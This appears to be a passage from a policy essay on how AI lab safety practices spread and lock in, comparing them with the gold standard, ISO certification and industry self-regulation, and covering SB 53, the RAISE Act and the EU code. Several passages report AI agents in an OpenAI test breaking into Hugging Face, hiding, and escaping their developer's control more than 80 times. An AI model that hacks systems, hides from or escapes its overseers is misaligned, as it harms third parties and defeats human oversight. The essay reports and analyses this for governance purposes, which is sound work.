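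A customer who does care about safety also needs a better lab to switch to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, mentions a tracker that grades companies on the promises they made at the Seoul summit. Anthropic got a B– and the other leading labs got a C or worse. Buyers can therefore find some information about safety, but no leading lab has an excellent grade.

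Governments are unusual customers because they also have to deal with the consequences of a disaster. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a US government centre evaluate models before release. These agreements are voluntary, as is the testing arrangement the White House set up by executive order in June. A government could go further by refusing to buy from any lab that had not taken part.

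### What happened when buyers demanded certificates

Buyers in other industries have spread standards by demanding that their suppliers meet them. One example is ISO 9000, a family of international standards for managing quality. Outside auditors certify that a company has suitable procedures and follows them, and many large buyers came to require the certificate.

In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (2002), Guler, Guillén and Macpherson studied how many ISO 9000 certificates were held in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They found that governments and foreign multinationals were the main sources of pressure to adopt the standard. Certificates also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, and between countries with similar positions in world trade, whose companies competed for the same customers.

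Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom? Trade, Environmental Governance, and ISO 14001*, examined a related standard for environmental management, using data on 108 countries over seven years. They found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had already done so. Meissner found the same pattern for gold, and a shared outside pressure could explain part of the pattern here too.

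ISO 14001 is the better comparison for AI safety. A buyer gets little direct benefit from a supplier's cleaner factory, just as a bank using an AI model gets little from the lab's precautions against biological weapons. Suppliers still paid for certification when they sold to countries that valued it. But both studies counted certificates, and a company can earn an ISO 14001 certificate by having a system for managing its environmental effects, without showing that it pollutes less.

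AI buyers would find it harder to make such a demand. They have no equivalent certificate that most labs accept, and only a few companies make frontier models. A carmaker can drop an uncertified supplier and buy the same part elsewhere, while a business that drops an AI lab may have to accept a less capable model.

### When nobody punishes a breach

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's association tried to enforce good practice among its members through a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and related matters, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that fell short.

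King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. They found no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than companies outside it.

We would expect this result if outsiders gave every member credit for joining but could not see what each one did. A careless company would then get the same benefit as a careful one while spending less. The result doesn't prove that the programme caused the slower improvement, because the companies that joined differed from those that didn't. Still, it is a reason to be wary of voluntary AI agreements such as the White House accord.

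### Investors and insurers

Investors could demand a higher return from a careless lab, much as foreign lenders were supposed to charge more to countries off gold. They have a reason to do so if they expect lawsuits, fines or an accident that turns the public against the company. But they also have a reason to discourage caution, because a delayed model brings in less revenue. The rise in Anthropic's share price after it announced its training delay suggests at most that investors tolerate some caution, not that they would punish a lab for refusing it.

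An insurer could charge a lab less for having better safeguards. Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion. Its expected loss is $20 million a year, so an insurer that believed a safeguard halved the risk could offer a discount of up to $10 million a year. The lab would accept the safeguard if it cost less than the discount.

Insurers estimate such figures for ordinary accidents from past claims, but they have no past claims for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. No insurer could cover the full loss from the worst disasters. A lab also has little reason to insure against harm if no court would hold it responsible. Pressure from insurers therefore depends on how much the law makes labs pay for the damage they cause.

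### How a lab's practice becomes a legal duty

California's AI safety law turned an existing industry practice into a requirement for large developers. In the law's text, reproduced as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough or did so consistently.

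A framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the dangers of using models internally. It must also explain how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If most labs brought in embedded evaluators, for example, the rest might have to address the practice in their frameworks, but they could do so without adopting it.

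According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's later law uses the same language as California's for what a framework must contain, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put California's law into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also credit it with inspiring the law in Illinois.

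The main rules in December 2026 were as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Under the code, signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations |
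| Main duties | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model | The same | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
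| Position | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU's code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply whether or not a company signs. The code gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply.

The number of operations measures how much computing went into a model. California counts later training as well as the original run, so a lab that used 6 × 10^25 operations at first and 5 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold.

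New York is already preparing to enforce its law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration site on 10 November and that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January.

### What legislators left out

Legislators mostly enacted what leading labs already did and dropped the requirements that would have constrained the labs more. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York also removed a ban on releasing models that posed too much risk, and both California and New York removed compulsory outside evaluation.

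California also lowered its maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. New York cut its maximum fines by the same nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

CSIS suggests that California's law may have produced a "lock-in effect". After it passed, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly became more like it. Illinois went further and required outside evaluation in a law that applies from 2027. If large labs have to arrange these evaluations for Illinois, other states could require them at little extra cost to the labs.

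A leading lab can therefore influence the law by showing that a practice is workable. It can also lobby. Anthropic published a set of proposed transparency rules and offered it to legislators as a template. CSIS compared nine sets of rules, found Anthropic's to be one of the two lightest, and was surprised that it left out measures to keep models secure. The principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 go much further.

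Anthropic has a commercial interest in such laws as well as a safety interest, because a lab that already follows a practice gains when its rivals have to follow it too, whatever its reason for starting. In the earlier model, a lab loses 8 by adopting a measure alone, but only 2 if a law binds every rival as well.

### Are the penalties large enough?

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that California requires to have a framework, and 0.002 percent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The state can fine a company for each violation, so the total could be higher, but delaying a major model could easily cost a leading lab far more. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, which is enough to affect even an expensive decision.

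The American fines are probably enough to make labs publish a framework, since writing one takes little work. They are less likely to make a lab keep a promise to stop training. The laws also let companies change their promises. In California, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its commitment to a fixed safety bar in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, as long as it explained why.

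Because companies write their own frameworks and can be fined for breaking them, they also have a reason to promise less. In the first public dispute over compliance, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog cannot take the case to court itself.

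The law also did little to expose the Hugging Face break-in. According to KQED, California did not require OpenAI to report it, because an incident generally has to kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The second reason is questionable. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, with an exception for tests designed to bring out that deception. OpenAI's test was instead designed to measure hacking. It is uncertain whether the agents' conduct met the rest of the definition.

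New York defines an incident in nearly the same way, so its shorter deadline might not have helped. But its new oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law.

California instead sued OpenAI under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November and accused the company of lacking safeguards and obstructing his investigation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies, and that it had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

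No court has ruled on these claims yet. If California wins, the case could put more pressure on labs than the fines for breaking a framework, because a lab could be liable for a dangerous test even if its framework allowed it. A win would also give insurers and investors a reason to look at how labs test their models. But the case rests partly on what OpenAI told the public, so cautious lawyers might advise other labs to publish fewer assurances.

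Congress could still change this by passing a law that overrides California's. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would build on the same kinds of duties but block state laws on AI development for three years. Such a law could extend the duties to the whole country, or stop states like Illinois from going further.

### Do EU rules spread abroad?

A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the rules of its strictest major market everywhere than to make a separate product for that market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" because EU rules, such as those on chemicals and privacy, have often spread this way.

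Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the EU's AI Act would spread beyond the EU, either de facto, with companies applying EU rules to their products elsewhere, or de jure, with other governments copying the rules. They thought both were likely for at least parts of the Act. But they were writing about a draft that didn't yet include the EU's rules for frontier models, so their forecast covers those rules only indirectly.

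Their reasoning still helps show which safeguards might spread. A de facto effect is more likely if the EU market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for it is expensive. Suppose a lab earns 10 from European sales, and following an EU rule everywhere would cost it 3. If a separate European version would cost 5, the lab follows the rule worldwide. If it would cost only 1, the lab makes the separate version and follows the rule only in Europe.

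If a lab changes how it trains a model to meet a safety standard, offering a version without that change would require training a second model, which is expensive. Securing the model's weights also protects every customer at once. But a lab can easily add a filter or publish a document only for Europe, so those measures are less likely to spread.

A lab can also postpone its European launch. In a 2026 study for GovAI, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, Lidiard and colleagues note that frontier companies have sometimes released new models in Europe late or not at all. If waiting loses a lab only a few months of European sales, the EU market puts less pressure on the lab than the market's size would suggest.

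CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules became so similar, and argues that they developed together. It points out that a 2023 US executive order set an influential early threshold for computing power, and that many of the same experts, campaigners and companies took part on both sides of the Atlantic. For instance, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU code.

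### Who escapes the pressure?

A well-funded lab that has not yet sold anything has no customers to lose. It also falls below the revenue threshold in California and New York, so neither state requires it to have a safety framework, even if its models are as capable as anyone's. If it passes the computing threshold, it still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about any model it releases. Recruits and investors have more influence over such a lab because it depends on both.

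Open-weight developers are harder to pressure because they publish the numbers that make up their models. Anyone can download such a model and keep using it, so a customer who later objects to the developer's conduct can't do much by leaving. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. California's law has no exemption for open-weight models, but its framework rules don't apply to developers that use less computing or earn less revenue. New York's legislators wrote, then removed, a clause on smaller models trained from larger ones. CSIS thinks it was aimed at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable open-weight models. The EU can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.

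Labs seldom publish how much computing they use, so outsiders can only estimate which leading labs pass the American threshold. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10^26 operations, none of them Anthropic's, but Chip Dispatch lists Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York.

These pressures are weakest for labs that sell mainly in China. Such labs would lose few American or European customers by refusing a safeguard, and a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the state. They also haven't joined the White House accord, which only American companies signed.

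Labs outside the rules also affect the labs that are regulated. Suppose every regulated lab adopts a safeguard, but unregulated labs could take a fifth of the business at risk. In the earlier model, a regulated lab then loses 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 in sales on top of the 2 it pays for the safeguard, so the penalty for refusing has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2. The increase is smaller if the unregulated labs' models are well behind and customers won't settle for them.

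## What if the standard that spreads is a poor one?

The pressures that could spread a good safety standard could also spread a bad one, and labs might then struggle to abandon it. Something like this may have happened with gold. Prices in the gold countries fell for about two decades after 1873, and several governments wanted to restore silver, but none would do so alone.

### What falling prices cost

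*The Crime of 1873: Back to the Scene* (Velde, 2002) reports that American prices fell by 1.7 percent a year from 1873 to 1896, then rose by 2 percent a year until 1913. Over the first 23 years, prices fell by about a third in total. If wheat fell as fast as other prices, a farmer who borrowed the price of 1,000 bushels in 1873 and repaid the same number of dollars in 1896 would have had to sell nearly 1,500 bushels.

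Falling prices benefited lenders at farmers' expense. A loan at 6 percent interest cost about 7.8 percent a year in real terms, because each dollar repaid bought more than the dollar lent. Lenders who expect prices to fall can charge less interest and still earn the same real return, but the NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), a research summary, describes past deflations as largely unexpected. American farmers also believed that the prices of their crops were falling faster than the prices of the goods they bought.

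In Germany, wholesale prices fell by almost 30 percent between 1872 and 1879, according to figures cited by Wiegand. Gold was only part of the cause, since the postwar boom had also collapsed. The slump weakened the liberals who had designed the new currency, and in 1879 a conservative coalition imposed tariffs. The move to gold, which was meant to protect Germany's trade, may therefore have helped empower politicians who taxed that trade.

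Officer lists bankers, manufacturers, merchants and creditors among the supporters of stable money, and farmers, miners and debtors among those who wanted inflation. Merchants also gained from the steady exchange rates under the gold standard.

The deflation ended largely by luck. In 1886 a prospector found an enormous gold deposit in the Witwatersrand region of South Africa. As the new gold reached the mints, prices recovered and debts became easier to repay.

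### Would two metals have been better?

Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quotes the economist Milton Friedman's conclusion that bimetallism always keeps prices steadier than at least one of the two metals would alone, and may keep them steadier than either would.

Suppose a country needs 2 percent more money each year to keep prices level, and the gold supply grows by 1 percent a year and the silver supply by 3 percent. Prices fall by about 1 percent a year if the country uses only gold, and rise by about 1 percent if it uses only silver. If it uses equal amounts of both, prices stay level.

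Friedman (1990), in *The Crime of 1873*, called the American coinage act of that year a mistake with highly adverse consequences. As Velde explains, Friedman estimated what would have happened if the United States had kept minting silver freely. In his estimate, American demand would have supported the price of silver, which in fact lost 55 percent of its value, and American prices would have been roughly stable until 1913, apart from some inflation in the 1890s.

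Velde finds weaknesses in this estimate. For instance, Friedman's equations leave out the existing stock of silver jewellery and tableware, which people can melt down and sell. In Velde's own model, the price of gold in silver stays stable for another twenty years, which supports part of Friedman's case, but the United States then suffers sharp inflation in the early twentieth century. By Velde's estimate, bimetallism would have helped borrowers in the 1880s at the expense of savers a generation later.

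The deflation may also have done little harm. In *Good versus Bad Deflation*, Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004) distinguish between prices that fall because businesses produce more and prices that fall because people have too little money to spend. They used a statistical model to separate the two causes in the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913. Both causes lowered prices in the late nineteenth century, but the shortage of money had little effect on output, and they judge the deflation "primarily good".

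This is a useful correction to the idea that falling prices meant a twenty-year depression. But the study starts in 1880, after the worst of Germany's slump, and it measures total output, which can grow even while farmers lose their land to creditors.

### Why nobody went back to silver

The United States called a conference in Paris in 1878 to restore bimetallism. Russell quotes the British delegate, George Goschen, who described a "vicious circle" in which states avoided silver because its price was falling, and its price kept falling because they avoided it. Yet Goschen would not support any declaration in favour of using both metals as full money. The European delegates agreed only that the world needed silver as well as gold, and that each state should choose for itself.

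Germany stayed away, and any country that reopened its mint to silver risked receiving Germany's unsold silver. Congress had also weakened the American position by ordering the Treasury to coin silver dollars, which encouraged European governments to wait to see whether the United States would absorb the surplus alone. Meissner thinks bimetallism was already unworkable by then, so he is not surprised that they were unenthusiastic.

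At the next conference, in 1881, nearly every offer had a condition. The Dutch would reopen their mints if all the great states of Europe and America did. The Bank of England would hold some silver in its reserves only if other countries went back to exchanging gold and silver at a fixed rate. The American delegate Allen Thurman rejected a smaller union without Britain and Germany because it might drain the United States of gold. The Dutch delegate Pierson told the British, "You have but to utter a word and the thing is done." They didn't, and the conference, which adjourned until April 1882, never met again.

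By the Brussels conference of 1892, governments would not agree even on a partial measure. Alfred de Rothschild, a British delegate, suggested that European governments buy silver to support its price. A committee revised this to 30 million ounces a year for five years, provided that the United States kept buying and that India and Mexico kept their mints open. The committee then voted seven to six that its members could not recommend the plan at home. Germany and Austria would not adopt bimetallism unless Britain did. The delegates adjourned without voting on any of the plans, and this conference never met again either.

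The earlier model of a country choosing gold shows why they were stuck. With *a* = 4 and *k* = 1, a country whose partners all use gold loses 5 if it returns to silver on its own: 4 from giving up steady exchange rates and 1 from changing its coins. If all the countries return together, each loses 1 and keeps its steady exchange rates. If steadier prices are worth 2 to each country, each gains 1 overall.

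A treaty might have solved this problem, and in 1880 the German scholar Otto Arendt proposed one between Germany, France and the United States. Ludwig Bamberger, who had helped bring Germany onto gold, thought such treaties were foolish. Wiegand reports that Bamberger said signing one meant promising never to have a war, a revolution or perhaps a failed harvest.

The dissertation *The other cross of gold* argues that American diplomats between 1878 and 1897 sought above all to change British policy, because so much of the world's commerce depended on Britain. It attributes their failure to political rivalry and ideology in Europe rather than to anything odd in the proposal. Britain had not recruited other countries to the gold standard in 1867, but by the 1880s its refusal to change policy was helping to keep them on it.

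### Leaving gold in the 1930s

Most countries suspended the gold standard during the First World War and restored it in the 1920s. It then made the Great Depression worse. A central bank that cut interest rates or issued more money to revive its economy risked losing its gold reserve, so governments that wanted to stay on gold often had to let wages and prices fall instead.

Britain returned to the gold standard in 1925 and left it in 1931. Officer lists more than a dozen countries and colonies as leaving that year, including Germany, Sweden, Finland and India. Italy stayed until 1934 and Poland until 1936. Britain's departure gave its trading partners a reason to leave, but a banking crisis was also hitting many of them at the time.

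*Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (Eichengreen and Sachs, 1985) compared ten European countries and found faster recoveries in those that let their currencies fall. By 1935 industrial output was about a fifth above its 1929 level in Sweden, which had left gold early, and more than a fifth below it in France, which was still on gold. With only ten countries, other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Eichengreen and Sachs also found that one country's devaluation tended to hurt its neighbours, though they argued that countries could have gained by devaluing together.

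In the 1930s, then, a country could leave the gold standard on its own and benefit, which few had believed possible in the 1880s. This changed because staying on gold had become very damaging by 1931. If the AI industry waited for a comparable crisis before abandoning a bad safety standard, it might act only after a disaster.

### How often is lock-in harmful?

Economists often illustrate harmful lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived although August Dvorak had designed a faster one. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) challenged this story. The strongest evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from wartime US Navy tests in which Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use his keyboard.

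*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) sets a stricter test. To show harmful lock-in, a critic must identify a better alternative that people could have recognised at the time and adopted at a worthwhile cost. A choice that turns out badly for reasons nobody could foresee doesn't qualify. The paper argues that critics have often asserted this kind of harm but seldom demonstrated it.

Germany's choice of gold in the early 1870s doesn't pass this test, because hardly anyone had predicted the boom in silver production that would have made bimetallism safer. The refusal to return to bimetallism in 1881 is a stronger candidate, because by then governments had seen prices fall and had an alternative to consider. But returning would have required agreement between governments that did not trust one another, and Velde's estimates suggest it would have caused inflation later. The conferences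 are good evidence that a country could not easily leave gold by itself, but weaker evidence that all of them would have been better off leaving together.

Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that whoever would profit from a better standard has a reason to help people switch. A keyboard maker could pay for typists' training, for example. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because much of the benefit of a better test for dangerous capabilities would go to the public, so no company could earn enough from the test to pay every lab to switch.

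### What a poor safety standard might look like

A company that writes its own thresholds can set them too high for its models to reach soon, or require only safeguards it already has. If rivals copy those thresholds, all of them will appear to meet the industry's standard. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (EconoTimes, 2026, republished from The Conversation) compares AI companies with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The comparison is a warning about self-regulation, but it isn't evidence that any lab has hidden a similar fault.

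Even an honest threshold can become outdated. OpenAI had to build a new hacking test because it learned so little from Astra's perfect score on a public benchmark. A number written into law, such as California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 operations, is harder to replace than a company's own test. If efficiency triples every year, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and escape the rules.

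Labs that all use the same test could also miss the same danger. Suppose four labs each rely on a test that has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If they share one test, the chance that none of them notices is 20 percent. If they use four tests that fail independently, that chance is 0.2^4, or 0.16 percent, and a lab that finds the danger can warn the rest.

But different tests help only if labs share what they find and act on it. If four labs use independent tests that each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger, and the labs don't warn each other, the chance that at least one lab misses it is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 percent, compared with 20 percent if they all use the same test. If one careless release is enough to cause a disaster, an industry of secretive labs may be safer with a common test. Requiring every lab to meet a common minimum, run some different tests of its own, and report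 serious findings would reduce both the risk that all the labs miss a danger and the risk that one of them does.

The Hugging Face break-in may have exposed a gap of this kind in both OpenAI's framework and California's law. Both focused on harm from a finished model, but the damage came from a test.

### Do the rules protect the leading labs?

Three days after Amodei's September essay, Trent argued in the blog post *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that the labs calling for audits and speed limits are those best able to afford them. He calls an agreement between labs to slow down "a cartel with a chaplain", and says that a $100 million training run is a negligible expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. He also quotes David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve itself.

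EconoTimes likewise suggests that expensive safety standards and chip export limits could block smaller rivals, especially Chinese ones. It adds that a pause could give labs an excuse for a plateau in their models' performance. The plateau is doubtful, since OpenAI had released Astra only twelve days before the article appeared.

The charge of protecting incumbents is more serious, but the laws passed so far don't support it well. The California and New York laws have a revenue threshold, so a startup spending $100 million on a training run could be exempt from the framework rules. Anthropic also offered legislators a light set of rules, which would have been an odd choice if it had wanted to burden its rivals with paperwork.

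The burden could still be uneven among the companies the laws do cover. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. Compulsory outside audits would probably widen the gap, since much of their cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Legislators could narrow it by scaling audits to the danger of a company's models or by paying for some of the testing.

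The remedies also differ in whom they burden. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays its own research and doesn't affect startups. An agreed speed limit is more suspect, because it could preserve the labs' current ranking. Trent doesn't object to Anthropic letting evaluators into its offices, and he accepts that agents able to write exploits and hide are a real security problem. A company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so we can't judge the rule by the company's motives alone.

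### The danger of too little lock-in

A lab can revise its own safety framework at any time, so a standard that is too easy to leave may be a greater danger for the labs than one that is too hard to leave. Labs could correct a bad rule more easily, but they could also drop a good one just when it became expensive to follow.

The gold standard was valuable partly because governments found it hard to abandon. Officer points out that contracts promised payment in gold, so a government that stopped redeeming its notes would cause many people to break their agreements. This made the government's promise to redeem them more believable, and traders relied on it.

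The promise still allowed for emergencies. Before the late 1870s, people understood that a government might suspend payment in gold during a war, but they expected it to resume afterwards at the old price, without devaluing its currency. Britain resumed payment in 1821 and the United States in 1879.

OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals doesn't promise that the company will restore its old safeguards once the rival improves. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and replaced its fixed commitment altogether. Neither company had agreements like gold contracts that would have made customers or partners worse off as soon as a promise changed.

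A lab could make its framework harder to weaken while still allowing the details to change. It could let its scientists replace an outdated test immediately, but require months of public notice and an outside review before it weakened a commitment to pause. It could also state when a suspended safeguard would return. Customers could write these conditions into their contracts, so they would have grounds to object if the lab broke one.

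At present, the industry has partly locked in the wrong things. The computing threshold is set in state law, though it is likely to become outdated, while the promises to stop training or hold back a model are mostly in documents that the companies can rewrite. The more immediate danger is that those promises are too easy to change.
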